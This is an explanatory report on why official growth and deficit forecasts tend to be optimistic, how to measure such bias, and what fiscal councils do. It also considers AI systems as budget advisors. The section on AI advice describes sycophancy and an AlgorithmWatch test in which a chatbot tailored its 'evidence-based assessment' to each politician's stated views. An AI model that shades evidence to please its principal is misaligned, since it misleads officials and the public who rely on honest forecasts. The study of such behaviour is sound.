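# Keeping AI advisors honest when their principals want favorable forecasts

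## Forecasts, principals and advisors

Officials need a forecast of economic growth before they can settle most of a government's budget, because growth affects tax revenue, spending on unemployment benefits, and the ratio of public debt to national income. Finance ministries have traditionally produced this forecast themselves, and on average they have been too optimistic. Many countries responded by setting up independent bodies to check or produce the forecast. More recently, some governments have started to use AI systems for the same kind of advisory work.

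Suppose a finance ministry is writing a five-year budget and asks an AI system to forecast growth and the deficit. The country's GDP is 1,000 billion, taxes bring in 40 percent of GDP, and the ministry plans to spend 470 billion in year five, when the law caps the deficit at 3 percent of GDP. If the economy grows by 1.5 percent a year, the year-five deficit is 3.6 percent of GDP, and the ministry has to find nearly 7 billion in higher taxes or lower spending. If it grows by 2 percent a year, the deficit is 2.6 percent and the ministry needs neither. These sums leave out inflation and much else, but the direction is right. Competent forecasters can disagree in good faith about half a percentage point, which makes the higher figure tempting. Everyone in the ministry knows which number the minister would like. The AI system may have that information too, because someone typed it in or attached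 the draft budget to the request.

The ministry here is the *principal*, the person or body that commissions a forecast and has a stake in the result. The AI system is the *advisor*, which can be any person, institution or AI system that produces or checks a forecast. The *official forecast* is the one on which the government bases its budget, whoever wrote it. *Forecast error* is the forecast minus the outcome, signed so that a positive number means the forecast was too favorable. A ministry that budgets for 2 percent growth and gets 1.5 percent has made an error of +0.5 percentage points. For deficits, the error is based on the budget balance (revenue minus spending), so a forecast balance of −2.6 percent of GDP and an outcome of −3.6 percent give an error of +1.0 percentage point.

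The ministry in this example is invented, but Russia's finance ministry is heading toward something similar. Finance minister Anton Siluanov wants AI to act as an assistant, provide a "second opinion" and help prepare forecasts, according to Век's news report *Силуанов обсудил со Сбером и Яндексом внедрение ИИ в работу Минфина* (2026). He wants it in full use across the ministry's main areas of work by the next budget cycle, with data security as the main condition. The ministry's budget policy document for 2027–2029 also includes a plan to use AI models in forecasting federal revenue, according to Ведомости's *Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* (2026).

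### Why a favorable number is worth having

The 3 percent cap in the example is a *fiscal rule*. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), defines a fiscal rule as a long-lasting numerical limit on a broad budget total. A rule can limit debt, the budget balance, spending or revenue. By the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one. Limits on debt and on the budget balance were the most common, and more than 100 countries used each. Governments adopt rules because saving in good years wins few votes. The UK House of Commons Library, quoted in Public Accountant's *How governments have created and cheated on fiscal rules*, says the rules are meant to push politicians toward "difficult choices about tax and spending".

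A favorable forecast is a way to avoid those choices. Parliament votes on the budget years before anyone can observe the deficit in year five, so at the time of the vote the rule can constrain only the forecast deficit. Some rules are designed this way. Alonso and colleagues point out that in the United Kingdom and the Eastern Caribbean Currency Union the limits bind only at a distant date. Other countries limit the structural balance, which is the budget balance adjusted for booms and slumps. The adjustment requires an estimate of how much the economy would produce in normal conditions, and economists have no universally accepted method for making one. An optimistic estimate makes more of today's deficit look temporary. Chile and Colombia delegate these estimates to panels of experts.

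The consequences of a favorable forecast come later, possibly under another minister, and may be small. Only about a third of countries have a mechanism that sets out what a government must do after it breaches a fiscal rule, according to the IMF's *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025), a blog post on the working paper. Between 2004 and 2024, countries exceeded their deficit limits 47 percent of the time and their debt limits 44 percent of the time. Forecasts explain only part of this, because the period includes a financial crisis and a pandemic, and many governments lawfully suspended their rules.

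### Bad luck, shared optimism and motivated optimism

Suppose the ministry budgets for 2 percent growth and gets 1.5. The error could have come from three places:

forecast error = bad luck + shared optimism + motivated optimism

Bad luck is whatever nobody could reasonably have foreseen. It can be large, and it can push revenue above or below the forecast. Asia Business Daily's *Where Did the 30 Trillion Won Tax Revenue Shortfall Come From?* (2024) reported that South Korea's tax revenue beat the forecast by 21.7 percent in 2021 and 15.3 percent in 2022, then fell short by 14.1 percent in 2023. When the article appeared, the finance ministry expected another shortfall, of 8.1 percent, for 2024. Counting that expected shortfall, revenue was above forecast on average over the four years, though the last two alone would suggest that the ministry forecasts too optimistically. Four years are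 far too few to show whether its forecasts are biased, but they do show how easily luck can be mistaken for bias. A new forecaster can't remove bad luck, but a government can prepare for it with a margin under the limit or an escape clause that lets it suspend the rule in an emergency. Two-thirds of fiscal rules had such a clause by 2024.

Shared optimism is the part of forecast error found even among forecasters with no stake in the result. For instance, they may all expect productivity to return to its old trend and be wrong for years. Making forecasters independent therefore doesn't correct it. The remedy is better models and a correction for the direction of past errors. An AI system that learned economics from decades of published forecasts could pick up the same optimism without anyone intending it.

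Motivated optimism comes from the principal's wishes and doesn't require anyone to lie. A forecaster makes dozens of defensible choices about data and assumptions, and one who takes the more hopeful option slightly more often than the evidence supports will end up with a number the principal likes. The remedy is institutional, either giving these choices to someone with nothing to gain or making them visible enough that outsiders can object.

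Luck tends to cancel out over many forecasts, but shared and motivated optimism don't. An error that stays positive on average over a long record is *optimism bias*, which can contain any mixture of the two. The mixture matters because they need different remedies. A country wastes money if it creates an independent forecaster to cure shared optimism, or if it buys a better model for a ministry whose minister picks the growth rate.

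### Independent fiscal institutions

Most institutional remedies for motivated optimism rely on an *independent fiscal institution*, or fiscal council, which is a publicly funded, non-partisan body that makes or assesses budget forecasts. The IMF's definition is broader and covers any permanent agency with a legal or executive mandate to assess a government's fiscal plans and performance publicly and free of partisan influence. *Independent Fiscal Institutions*, a presentation by the OECD economist Casey, argues that governments' short-termism and bias toward deficits create a need for "referees" for both rules and forecasts.

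The IMF counted 54 fiscal councils at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2010. Fewer than half of the countries with fiscal rules have one. Some are offices of parliament, as in Canada, Italy and the United States. France and Finland attach theirs to the national audit office, Belgium and Croatia attach theirs to the executive, and Chile's is outside the government. The smallest has a staff of three and the largest more than 200, according to *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), the manual for the IMF's count.

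For forecasting, what a council does matters more than where it sits. Some councils are producers, which write forecasts of their own. The United Kingdom's Office for Budget Responsibility is one, and its forecast is the official one. An assessor leaves the forecasting to the ministry and judges the result, as Austria's Fiscal Advisory Council has done with economic forecasts since a 2021 reform widened its mandate. A commentator has no formal part in the forecast and gives opinions on budgets and rules, which is roughly the position of Aruba's Financial Supervision Board. Many councils do more than one of these jobs, so the shares overlap:

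| Task | Share of the 54 councils |
|---|---|
| Assess forecasts | 81% |
| Monitor fiscal rules | 78% |
| Recommend policies | 74% |
| Analyze long-term sustainability | 63% |
| Estimate the cost of measures | 39% |
| Prepare forecasts | 31% |

About 17 councils prepare forecasts, but according to Alonso and colleagues, only a handful of countries require the government to use those forecasts in its budget. A softer arrangement is *comply or explain*, under which a government must follow its advisor's view or state publicly why it does not. Grenada, Spain and the United Kingdom have versions of it. The IMF's figures cover what the law provides, not whether ministers respect it, so some of the 54 councils counted may have little influence.

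### What officials do with AI advice

AI advisors add the problem of *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or please its user beyond what the evidence warrants. A worry or party affiliation stated in the request can be enough to bias the answer, even if the user doesn't ask for agreement. One cause is training that rewards answers people approve of.

*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a review by the German and Swiss watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, includes a small test that suggests how this could happen in government. The prompt contained two emails about AI regulation, one supposedly from the office of a center-left German politician who worried about market concentration, and the other from the office of the center-right Friedrich Merz, who worried about compliance costs. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The chatbot told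 the first that strong regulation had the better support and the second that caution against sweeping regulation did, both with medium confidence. The prompt had asked for replies "maximally helpful to this recipient", which invites some tailoring, and changing the addressee had no such effect in other trials. But the contradiction appeared under the heading "evidence-based assessment", the one part of the reply that should not have depended on the addressee.

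Officials have wide access to AI tools, but it is less clear how much they rely on them. In the United Kingdom, departments give officials, ministers and special advisers approved generative AI tools, according to a ministerial answer of June 2026 on Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport* (2026) page. In the civil service's 2025 staff survey, which drew 343,961 responses, 27 percent said that AI saved them at least an hour a week. Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*, reports that the figure was at least 50 percent at HM Treasury. The survey doesn't distinguish time saved on formatting from time saved on judging a growth forecast. Apolitical (2026), a platform for public servants, puts the share of public servants who use generative AI at 76 percent, but this is its own figure and doesn't show what they use it for.

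A few governments have given AI a formal advisory post. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that an AI system would become an advisory member of its Cabinet from January 2026 (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). In September 2026 it approved a Cabinet adviser made up of 32 specialized assistants that will analyze policies, assess their impact and make recommendations (Aletihad, *AI adviser to work with ministers 24/7*, 2026). In South Korea, a government-funded laboratory has built a "digital twin" model for real-time tax forecasting, which one of its researchers presented at a conference described by KDI, a Korean research institute. Such a model may involve no conversation, and so no user to please, but the people who choose its settings still have others to please. *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions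 from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but that departments forbid using them to generate answers to members of parliament or the media.

Evidence of what ministers ask chatbots is scarcer. *New Scientist* obtained seven ChatGPT prompts from Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, through a freedom of information request. In one he asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and in another he asked for podcasts to appear on. The government rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister, which is consistent with his account only if using them to think about policy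 counts as private.

The Institute for Government, a British think tank, expects chatbots to help ministers challenge their officials, and also to give them superficial talking points that they become too attached to. A minister who dislikes the ministry's growth forecast can now get another opinion from a chatbot in a minute, without any official knowing what they asked.

These sources cover access, time saved and a handful of prompts. None of them includes the evidence that matters most here, which is an AI-written forecast alongside what the principal wanted and what went into the budget. The tools also change faster than researchers can study them. For example, the British government's in-house chatbot, Redbox, had over 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, and by October the government was winding it down.

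The rules for forecasters are much better documented, but they assume the forecaster is human. A council economist has a reputation outside the ministry, has colleagues who would notice a strange number, and can resign in public. An AI system has none of these protections, and the ministry can rewrite its instructions, replace it with another model, or repeat the question until it gets a welcome answer. But it is easy to ask an AI system the same question twice, once with the minister's hopes attached and once without, and have it answer the second time with no memory of the first, which is impossible with an economist. It is therefore an open question which protections for human forecasters carry over to AI advisors.

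## Measuring optimism in a forecasting record

To test a forecaster for optimism, an evaluator compares past forecasts with outcomes and checks whether the errors lean to one side. Choosing which numbers to compare is harder than the arithmetic, because some choices can make an optimistic forecast look pessimistic. An evaluator should make these choices before looking at the errors.

### Choosing what to compare

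The first step in measuring optimism is to give forecast errors a consistent sign. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for Congress, counts overestimates of revenue, spending and the deficit all as positive, even though overestimating revenue is optimistic and overestimating the deficit is pessimistic. In its review of fiscal year 2025, CBO (2026) lists its June 2024 projections as off by −$334 billion for revenue, −$121 billion for spending and +$214 billion for the deficit. If positive instead means too favorable, the errors become −$334 billion for revenue, +$121 billion for spending and −$214 billion for the budget balance. The first two now add up to the third, apart from rounding, and the negative total shows that CBO was too pessimistic overall.

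Measured optimism also depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead the forecaster was looking. The United Kingdom's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes two five-year forecasts a year, so each year is forecast about ten times, according to the OBR's *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a guide to its methods. These aren't ten separate tests, since one unexpected recession would make most of them wrong. They can also miss in opposite directions. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) shows that its March 2023 forecast for growth in 2024 was 0.7 percentage points too high, while its March 2024 forecast for the same year was 0.3 points too low. The cleanest record has one forecast for each year, always made at the same horizon. An evaluator who wants several horizons should keep a separate record for each, as CBO (2025) does for the first two and the first five years of its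 economic forecasts.

The evaluator also has to choose a data vintage, because statistical agencies keep revising their estimates of what happened. British tax and other receipts in 2024–25 matched the OBR's March 2024 forecast almost exactly in pounds. As a share of GDP, however, they were 2.1 percentage points below forecast, which makes the forecast look very optimistic. The shortfall arose largely because the statistics office had meanwhile raised its estimate of the size of the economy.

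*Authorities’ Fiscal Forecasts in Latin America* (Hadzi-Vaskov, Ricci and colleagues, 2021) takes most outcomes from the budget documents that governments published a year after the forecast year began. An early vintage like this is close to what the forecaster was trying to predict, but it relies on the finance ministry's own figures. A later vintage has better data but more changes of definition. Either can work if the evaluator uses it for the whole record.

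### Accuracy and bias

An accurate forecaster makes small errors. An unbiased forecaster makes errors that cancel out over time, however large they are. Imagine two forecasters with four years of growth forecasts each. Anna's errors are +2, −2, +2 and −2 percentage points, and Ben's are +0.3, +0.2, +0.4 and +0.3. Ben is far more accurate, but he is the one with a bias. The two properties are related by a formula:

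average squared error = (mean error)² + variance of the errors

Anna's average squared error is 4, all of it variance. Ben's is only 0.095, but 0.09 of that comes from his bias.

CBO's record on revenue is more like Anna's. Its projections for the coming budget year had an average absolute error, which ignores whether a forecast was too high or too low, of about 6 percent between 1983 and 2024. But *On the performance of US fiscal forecasts* (2020) found that the mean of its errors between 1984 and 2016 was relatively close to zero. The OBR, by contrast, found that it had consistently underestimated insurance premium tax, a minor tax. If a ministry publishes only its average absolute error, the public can't tell whether its forecasts are optimistic.

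### The mean-error test

Suppose a finance ministry has published twelve yearly growth forecasts. In this invented example the mean error is +0.5 percentage points, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the errors scatter around their mean, is 1.5. The ministry may be optimistic, or it may have had a few bad years. To judge which, the evaluator needs the *standard error*, which measures how far luck alone typically moves a mean of this many years:

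standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of years) = 1.5 ÷ √12 = 0.43

t = mean error ÷ standard error = 0.5 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 1.2

By convention, an evaluator treats the mean as more than luck only if t reaches about 2, or 2.2 for a record this short. An unbiased forecaster with the same scatter would have a mean at least this far from zero, in either direction, more than a quarter of the time. The true bias could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to +1.5 points, so the record doesn't establish whether the ministry's forecasts are biased.

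More years would help, but slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of years. For t to reach 2 with the same mean and scatter, the record would need (2 × 1.5 ÷ 0.5)² = 36 years. Even then, a ministry with a true bias of 0.5 points would escape detection about half the time, because chance can pull the measured mean below 0.5. Over 36 years the ministry will also have changed its models, staff and ministers many times, so the record would combine the work of several different forecasters.

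Pooling forecasts from many countries adds less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because the countries go through the same recessions. In a draft of *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, Frankel and Schreger (2014) pooled 350 official growth forecasts and treated each as separate evidence. The mean error one year ahead was 0.32 points with a standard error of 0.13, which is statistically significant. In a later version with a slightly different sample, Frankel and Schreger (2016) allowed for shocks that hit several countries at once or last more than a year. The mean error was 0.47 points with a standard error of 0.49, which is not statistically significant.

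A mean error of zero doesn't rule out a bias either. Some forecasters are too high when they expect a lot and too low when they expect little, and those errors cancel. Hadzi-Vaskov and colleagues looked for this in six Latin American countries with the Mincer–Zarnowitz test, which fits a line through the data:

outcome = a + b × forecast

When outcomes are regressed on forecasts, an unbiased forecaster has an intercept, a, of 0 and a slope, b, of 1. For revenue as a share of GDP, the estimates are 7.3 and 0.63, so a forecast of 30 percent of GDP corresponds to an outcome of about 26 percent, and a forecast of 15 percent to an outcome of nearly 17. The tests rejected unbiasedness for both revenue and spending but not for the budget balance, where the two biases tended to offset each other, so testing only the deficit forecasts would have missed both.

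### Separating policy, data and judgment

Some errors have little to do with the forecaster. If parliament cuts a tax after the forecast comes out, revenue will fall short however good the forecast was. The OBR therefore splits its errors into four parts, in a fixed order. It first puts the forecast and the outcome on the same accounting basis, then removes the estimated effect of policies announced after the forecast. Next it runs the actual figures for profits, investment and so on through the tax and spending models it used at the time, to see how much of the error came from its economic forecast. The rest comes from the models and the forecasters' judgment.

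In March 2015 the OBR forecast £42.9 billion of onshore corporation tax for 2016–17. The outcome was £53.5 billion, and it explained the gap as follows:

| Source of the gap | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Change in accounting method | 4.3 |
| Later policy changes | 0.8 |
| Economic forecast | 0.9 |
| Models and judgment | 4.7 |
| Total (parts don't sum exactly because of rounding) | 10.6 |

About half of the apparent pessimism had nothing to do with the OBR's view of the economy or tax receipts. Policies announced after a forecast can change the outcome much more than they did here. The OBR's March 2024 forecast for government borrowing in 2024–25 was £65 billion too low, and the OBR attributes £26 billion of the extra spending to policies announced afterward.

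Whether a forecast looks optimistic depends on what counts as policy. CBO removes the effects of later legislation, but not of most changes the administration makes on its own, because these can be hard to separate from other influences. In 2025 the administration raised tariffs sharply after CBO had finished its January projections. The projected deficit was $101 billion larger than the actual one, which was pessimistic. Excluding customs duties, however, the projections were slightly optimistic, because the actual deficit was $13 billion larger than projected.

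Removing the effect of policy changes from forecast errors can also excuse a biased forecaster. Suppose a ministry gets its deficit forecast under the legal cap by assuming spending cuts that nobody expects the government to make. When the government abandons the cuts, the evaluator records a policy change and most of the error disappears, even though the forecast was optimistic because it assumed those cuts. It is safer to compute the mean error with and without the adjustment, and to be suspicious if the adjustment nearly always favors the ministry.

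This procedure locates an error without showing whether it came from shared or motivated optimism.

### Comparing forecasts made at the same time

An evaluator can tell these apart by comparing each official forecast with a benchmark, which is a forecast of the same quantity made at the same time by people with no stake in the result. Suppose that a panel of private forecasters also published a growth forecast in each of the invented ministry's twelve years. The ministry's forecast was higher by 0.3 points on average, and the gap had a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error is 0.4 ÷ √12 = 0.12, and t is about 2.6. Twelve years are now enough to detect the gap, even though the mean gap is smaller than the mean error.

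The test is stronger because the outcome drops out:

(official forecast − outcome) − (benchmark − outcome) = official forecast − benchmark

Suppose that in one year the ministry forecasts growth of 2.3 percent, the panel forecasts 2.0, and a financial crisis shrinks the economy by 4 percent. The errors are 6.3 and 6.0 points, but the gap between the forecasts is still 0.3. In the mean-error test, the ministry's error that year would add about half a point to a twelve-year mean, as much as the mean error in the example. Frankel and Schreger therefore used private forecasts, made within two months of the official ones, to check whether the 2008 recession explained earlier findings of optimism. Parliament can also look at the gap before it votes on the budget, because measuring it doesn't require outcomes. Comparing an AI advisor's blind and informed runs applies the same idea.

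If the private panel is as prone to shared optimism as the ministry, the mean gap of 0.3 points estimates motivated optimism. The remaining 0.2 points of the mean error then come from shared optimism and luck, but twelve years are far too few to tell how much comes from each.

Real forecasts are harder to compare because they differ in their assumptions and dates. For its 2027 budget, the US administration forecast growth of 3.5 percent over the four quarters of 2026, compared with 1.8 percent in the Blue Chip survey of private forecasters and 2.2 percent from CBO. As the White House (2026) points out, the administration's forecast assumes that the president's proposals take effect, CBO's assumes that current law stays as it is, and the private forecasters' assumptions aren't fully known. The administration also finished its forecast in early November 2025, while the others date from September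 and October. So the gap of 1.7 points over Blue Chip includes optimism about growth, optimism about what Congress will pass, and perhaps some newer information. The administration is also above Blue Chip in every later year to 2036, but those years all belong to one forecast, so they don't count as ten more observations.

A benchmark can also be biased. *How Accurate Are Private Sector Fiscal Forecasts* found that private forecasts of the budget balance in nine advanced economies were typically optimistic between 1993 and 2013. A small gap therefore shows only that the ministry is no more optimistic than the panel. International organizations may be a worse benchmark because, as Frankel and Schreger note, governments can pressure them before they publish.

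Private forecasters may also start from the official figure and adjust it a little, because they assume the ministry knows something they don't or because they don't want to stand out. This pulls the benchmark toward the ministry's figure and makes the gap between the two too small. Forecasts that the panel completed before the ministry published avoid most of this problem, but they use slightly older information.

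The ministry's higher forecast may be the better one if the ministry knows more, for example about recent tax payments or measures it is about to announce. An evaluator can help settle this by checking whether the official forecast errors are largest in the years when the gap between the ministry's forecast and the benchmark is largest. If each extra point of gap goes with about one extra point of error, the ministry's additional optimism was wrong. If the errors are no larger in those years, the ministry probably had good reasons for it. Luck affects this check more than the benchmark test, so it needs a long record or many countries.

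### When errors cost more in one direction

Both tests treat zero as the right answer, but a careful forecaster may miss it on purpose. If growth falls short, a government may have to make sudden cuts or break its fiscal rule. If growth beats the forecast, it has money left over. Suppose that each point of overestimated growth does three times as much harm as a point of underestimated growth. The forecast with the lowest expected cost is then the one that satisfies

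chance that growth falls below the forecast = cost of forecasting too low ÷ (cost of forecasting too low + cost of forecasting too high) = 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25 percent

If the uncertainty is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that forecast is about 1 point below the middle of the range. Over many years, this forecaster's mean error will be about −1 point, even though the forecaster understands the economy perfectly.

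A minister who expects to leave office before any shortfall appears may be hurt more by a low forecast than by a high one, and the same formula then gives a forecast above the middle. Motivated optimism can be this same calculation, weighing errors by their harm to the principal instead of the public. Caution and optimism can also cancel out. A ministry that normally subtracts a point for safety but stops doing so before elections could have a mean error close to zero while adjusting its forecasts to suit the minister.

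A benchmark also helps show whether pessimistic forecasts reflect a deliberate safety margin. In Frankel and Schreger's data, Canada's official forecasts of the budget balance one year ahead were too pessimistic by an average of 0.86 percent of GDP over 19 years, while private forecasts were too pessimistic by 0.82 percent. Either the government added almost no caution of its own or the private forecasters were following its lead. An evaluator could tell which more easily if governments published their central forecast and their safety margin as separate numbers.

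## How optimistic official forecasts have been

In the decades before 2010, most governments that published forecasts expected faster growth and smaller deficits than they got. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts from 33 countries with the outcomes. The average errors were positive at every horizon and grew with it:

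| Years ahead | Budget balance (% of GDP) | Growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

US and UK forecasts of the budget balance three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3 percent of GDP, roughly the size of the two countries' average deficit. In effect, both governments kept wrongly forecasting that the deficit would be gone in three years. In 2001 the White House projected surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which Frankel considers a major reason Congress agreed to long-term tax cuts. The ten-year outlook soon became a $5 trillion deficit.

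Much of the error in budget forecasts came from growth forecasts. In Frankel's data, each percentage point that growth fell below its forecast lowered the budget balance by about half a percent of GDP relative to its forecast. Growth forecasts two years ahead were 1.1 points too high, which accounts for nearly 0.6 of the 0.8 percent of GDP error in budget forecasts.

These averages depend heavily on Europe and on one recession. Twenty-six of the 33 countries are European, because EU rules require governments to report their forecasts. Many of these countries have a three-year record only for 2001 to 2009.

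Governments' forecasts were also more optimistic when made during a boom. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, measured this for 17 European countries. For each percent that output was above trend when a forecast was made, the forecast overstated the budget balance by an extra 0.6 percent of GDP one year ahead and 1.9 percent three years ahead. Hindsight may explain some of this, because the trend includes data from later years. If growth slowed after a forecast, the forecast was more likely to be too high, and the year it was made was more likely to count as a boom. But the results were generally similar when they used recent growth instead, which forecasters could have known at the time. Frankel found that errors were also larger when output was far below trend. Officials seem to have expected booms to last and slumps to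 end quickly.

### Forecasts under the 3 percent limit

The EU's Stability and Growth Pact limits a government's deficit to 3 percent of GDP and its debt to 60 percent. Each year, governments send the European Commission, the EU's executive, a budget plan with forecasts for the next several years. Countries that use the euro risk sanctions, or at least political embarrassment, if they exceed the deficit limit.

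Frankel and Schreger found only one case before the 2008 financial crisis in which a euro country forecast a deficit above the 3 percent limit two years ahead. Yet actual deficits exceeded that limit more often in euro countries than in countries outside the euro.

Greece is the most extreme example. In 2000 its government forecast a deficit below 2 percent of GDP for 2001, a deficit below 1 percent for 2002, and a surplus for 2003. The actual deficit was between 4 and 5 percent. According to Frankel and Schreger, the government responded by changing its forecasts instead of its fiscal policy, and for the next ten years it kept predicting steady progress toward a balanced budget. Statistical agencies can revise deficit figures years later, so part of the error may come from the government's estimate of its starting deficit.

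When officials use forecasts to enforce a rule, governments have a reason to respond this way. Frankel estimates that a government expecting a deficit of 3.4 percent of GDP can forecast 3 percent instead by assuming about 0.8 percentage points more growth. If the growth doesn't happen, the government can blame events outside its control, and nobody can prove what an unbiased forecast would have been. The Pact's main penalty, a fine, would also have increased the deficit it was meant to reduce, so governments had reason to doubt that they would ever pay it.

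Governments should be less tempted to issue optimistic forecasts if a deficit rule applies to results. Frankel tested this with countries in the five years before they joined the euro, when admission depended on their actual deficits. Their growth forecasts were too high, but their budget forecasts had no detectable optimism bias. Frankel attributes this to the governments having nothing to gain from exaggerating their budget prospects. They did have a reason to understate their actual deficits, though, so such a rule needs trustworthy statistics.

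Frankel and Schreger also compared the budget forecasts of euro countries whose deficits already exceeded 3 percent of GDP with those of non-euro countries in the same position. The euro countries' forecasts were too favorable by an additional 1.8 percent of GDP one year ahead and 2.2 percent two years ahead, although the second estimate is less certain. Euro membership alone made no statistically significant difference.

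This comparison doesn't prove that optimism jumped exactly at 3 percent. When Frankel and Schreger allowed for euro countries becoming steadily more optimistic as their deficits grew, crossing the limit had no statistically significant additional effect. The near absence of forecasts above 3 percent is better evidence that the limit itself mattered. Averaging errors over all forecasts could miss this bias, so tests of any advisor, human or AI, should include cases where the honest answer is just over a legal limit.

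### How much of the optimism private forecasters shared

Private forecasters didn't have to satisfy the Pact, so their errors help show how much of the official optimism came from governments' wishes. In their 2014 draft, which covers 31 countries, Frankel and Schreger paired official forecasts with the average private forecast from a monthly survey by the firm Consensus Economics. The 2016 version covers 26 countries. The two-year-ahead results were:

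| Quantity and version | Official error | Private error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2014 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Growth, 2016 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 0.13 |
| Budget balance, 2014 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Budget balance, 2016 | 1.06 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

In the 2014 draft, only about a seventh of the error in official growth forecasts was specific to governments. If every government had used the private growth forecast, the forecasts would still have been about one percentage point too high. Some of that remaining error was bad luck rather than shared optimism, because the data include the financial crisis. In the 2016 version, neither the official nor the private growth error is statistically different from zero, but the difference between them is.

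The difference may understate motivated optimism if private forecasters partly copied official figures. But the conclusion about growth would change only if they had copied a lot of the optimism. Two years ahead, private forecasts for Denmark and Finland were more optimistic than the governments' own.

Budget forecasts were more politically distorted than growth forecasts. The part specific to governments was about a quarter of the official error in the 2014 version and almost half in the 2016 version. The increase is at least partly due to a change of sample, because the later version left out countries whose fiscal year differs from the calendar year, including Canada and the United States. The ten countries that remained in the two-year comparison were all EU members. The larger share in this sample fits the idea that governments shade their forecasts more when a deficit limit applies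 to them, but it isn't a clean test of it. Italy's official forecasts of its budget balance were too favorable by 1.55 percent of GDP, compared with 0.67 percent for private forecasts. Germany's official and private forecasts were both slightly too pessimistic.

Official and private forecasters differed most clearly around the 3 percent deficit limit. Private forecasters readily predicted that euro countries would exceed it, usually correctly, and their forecasts didn't bunch on the permitted side. Shared optimism can't explain this difference, since both groups were forecasting the same economies. Motivated optimism therefore explained little of the average error in growth forecasts but much of the error in the deficit forecasts that determined whether a government appeared to comply.

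Frankel and Schreger also tested whether official forecasts missed by more when they were further above private ones. In the 2014 draft, each extra point by which the official budget balance forecast exceeded the private one was associated with an extra 0.61 points of error two years ahead and 0.93 points one year ahead, so nearly all of the extra optimism at one year turned out to be wrong.

The exact numbers aren't reliable. In the 2016 version, the one-year estimate fell to 0.65 and was no longer statistically significant, while the two-year estimate rose to 1.07 and was significant. All four estimates are closer to 1 than to 0, so there is little sign that finance ministries knew something that private forecasters didn't. The relationship was also weaker when Frankel and Schreger compared different years within the same country. A large gap is therefore a better sign of an optimistic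 government than of that government's most optimistic years. Greece's government, for instance, forecast faster growth than private forecasters did in 11 of 12 years.

### Elections

Several researchers have found that forecasts are more optimistic around elections. Frankel and Schreger cite Brück and Stephan, who concluded in 2006 that euro governments had manipulated deficit forecasts before elections since the Pact began. They also cite similar findings for EU budget plans and for American states.

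Election timing is useful evidence because forecasters who are merely slow to notice weaker growth have no reason to be slower just before a vote. But a government may also increase spending before an election, after the forecast is finished, and the deficit would then exceed even an honest forecast.

Merola and Pérez (2012), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, found that governments' forecasting record was no worse than that of international organizations, whose own forecasts also showed political distortions. According to Hadzi-Vaskov and colleagues, the later published version of this work found evidence that the organizations were too optimistic in the year before elections. The organizations may have bowed to pressure, relied on information from the finance ministry, or failed to foresee pre-election spending.

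Growth forecasts could help separate these explanations. Extra spending tends to raise growth for a while, so an honest growth forecast should turn out too low. If official growth forecasts are too high before elections, and by more than private ones, surprise spending is probably not the cause.

### Cautious and accurate governments

Chile's official forecasts were an exception. In Frankel's data, its budget forecasts had no optimism bias, and its growth forecasts one year ahead were 0.8 points too low on average. Frankel credits the institutions that Chile created in 2000 to keep politicians away from the forecast. Luck probably helped too, because the price of copper, one of Chile's main exports, rose strongly between 2003 and 2008 and brought in more revenue. In Frankel and Schreger's later data, the government's one-year forecasts of the budget balance were too pessimistic by 0.86 percent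 of GDP, nearly as much as private forecasts, which were too pessimistic by 0.94 percent.

Canada's private forecasters were also about as pessimistic as its government. The government had underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but it overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. Its growth forecasts remained optimistic, at 0.58 points too high two years ahead, so a finance ministry can evidently be too hopeful about the economy and still budget cautiously enough to avoid a shortfall.

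Dutch official forecasts have been closer to accurate. Frankel and Schreger cite a study that found Dutch budget plans unbiased on average from 1958 to 2009. But in the more recent data that Frankel and Schreger matched with private forecasts, official growth forecasts two years ahead were 0.69 points too high, and private ones were 0.58 points too high.

Earlier studies also found that Britain, Finland and Sweden tended to overestimate their deficits. Frankel suggests that Britain and Sweden may have done so because they weren't trying to join the euro and had less reason to promise small deficits. Finland doesn't fit this explanation, because it was one of the euro's first members. Britain's record also depends on the period and the forecast horizon, since its three-year forecasts in Frankel's own data have large errors.

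Outside Europe, Hadzi-Vaskov and colleagues found no general optimism about the budget balance in most of the six Latin American countries they studied, using forecasts from 2000 to 2018. In South Africa the direction of the errors changed over time, which a single average can hide. Frankel found the country's budget forecasts too pessimistic on average, and *Historical Treasury Budget forecast errors*, an analysis by the South African consultancy Codera, describes slightly pessimistic budgets from 2010 to 2015 and optimistic ones from 2016 to 2019.

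### Whether the pattern has lasted

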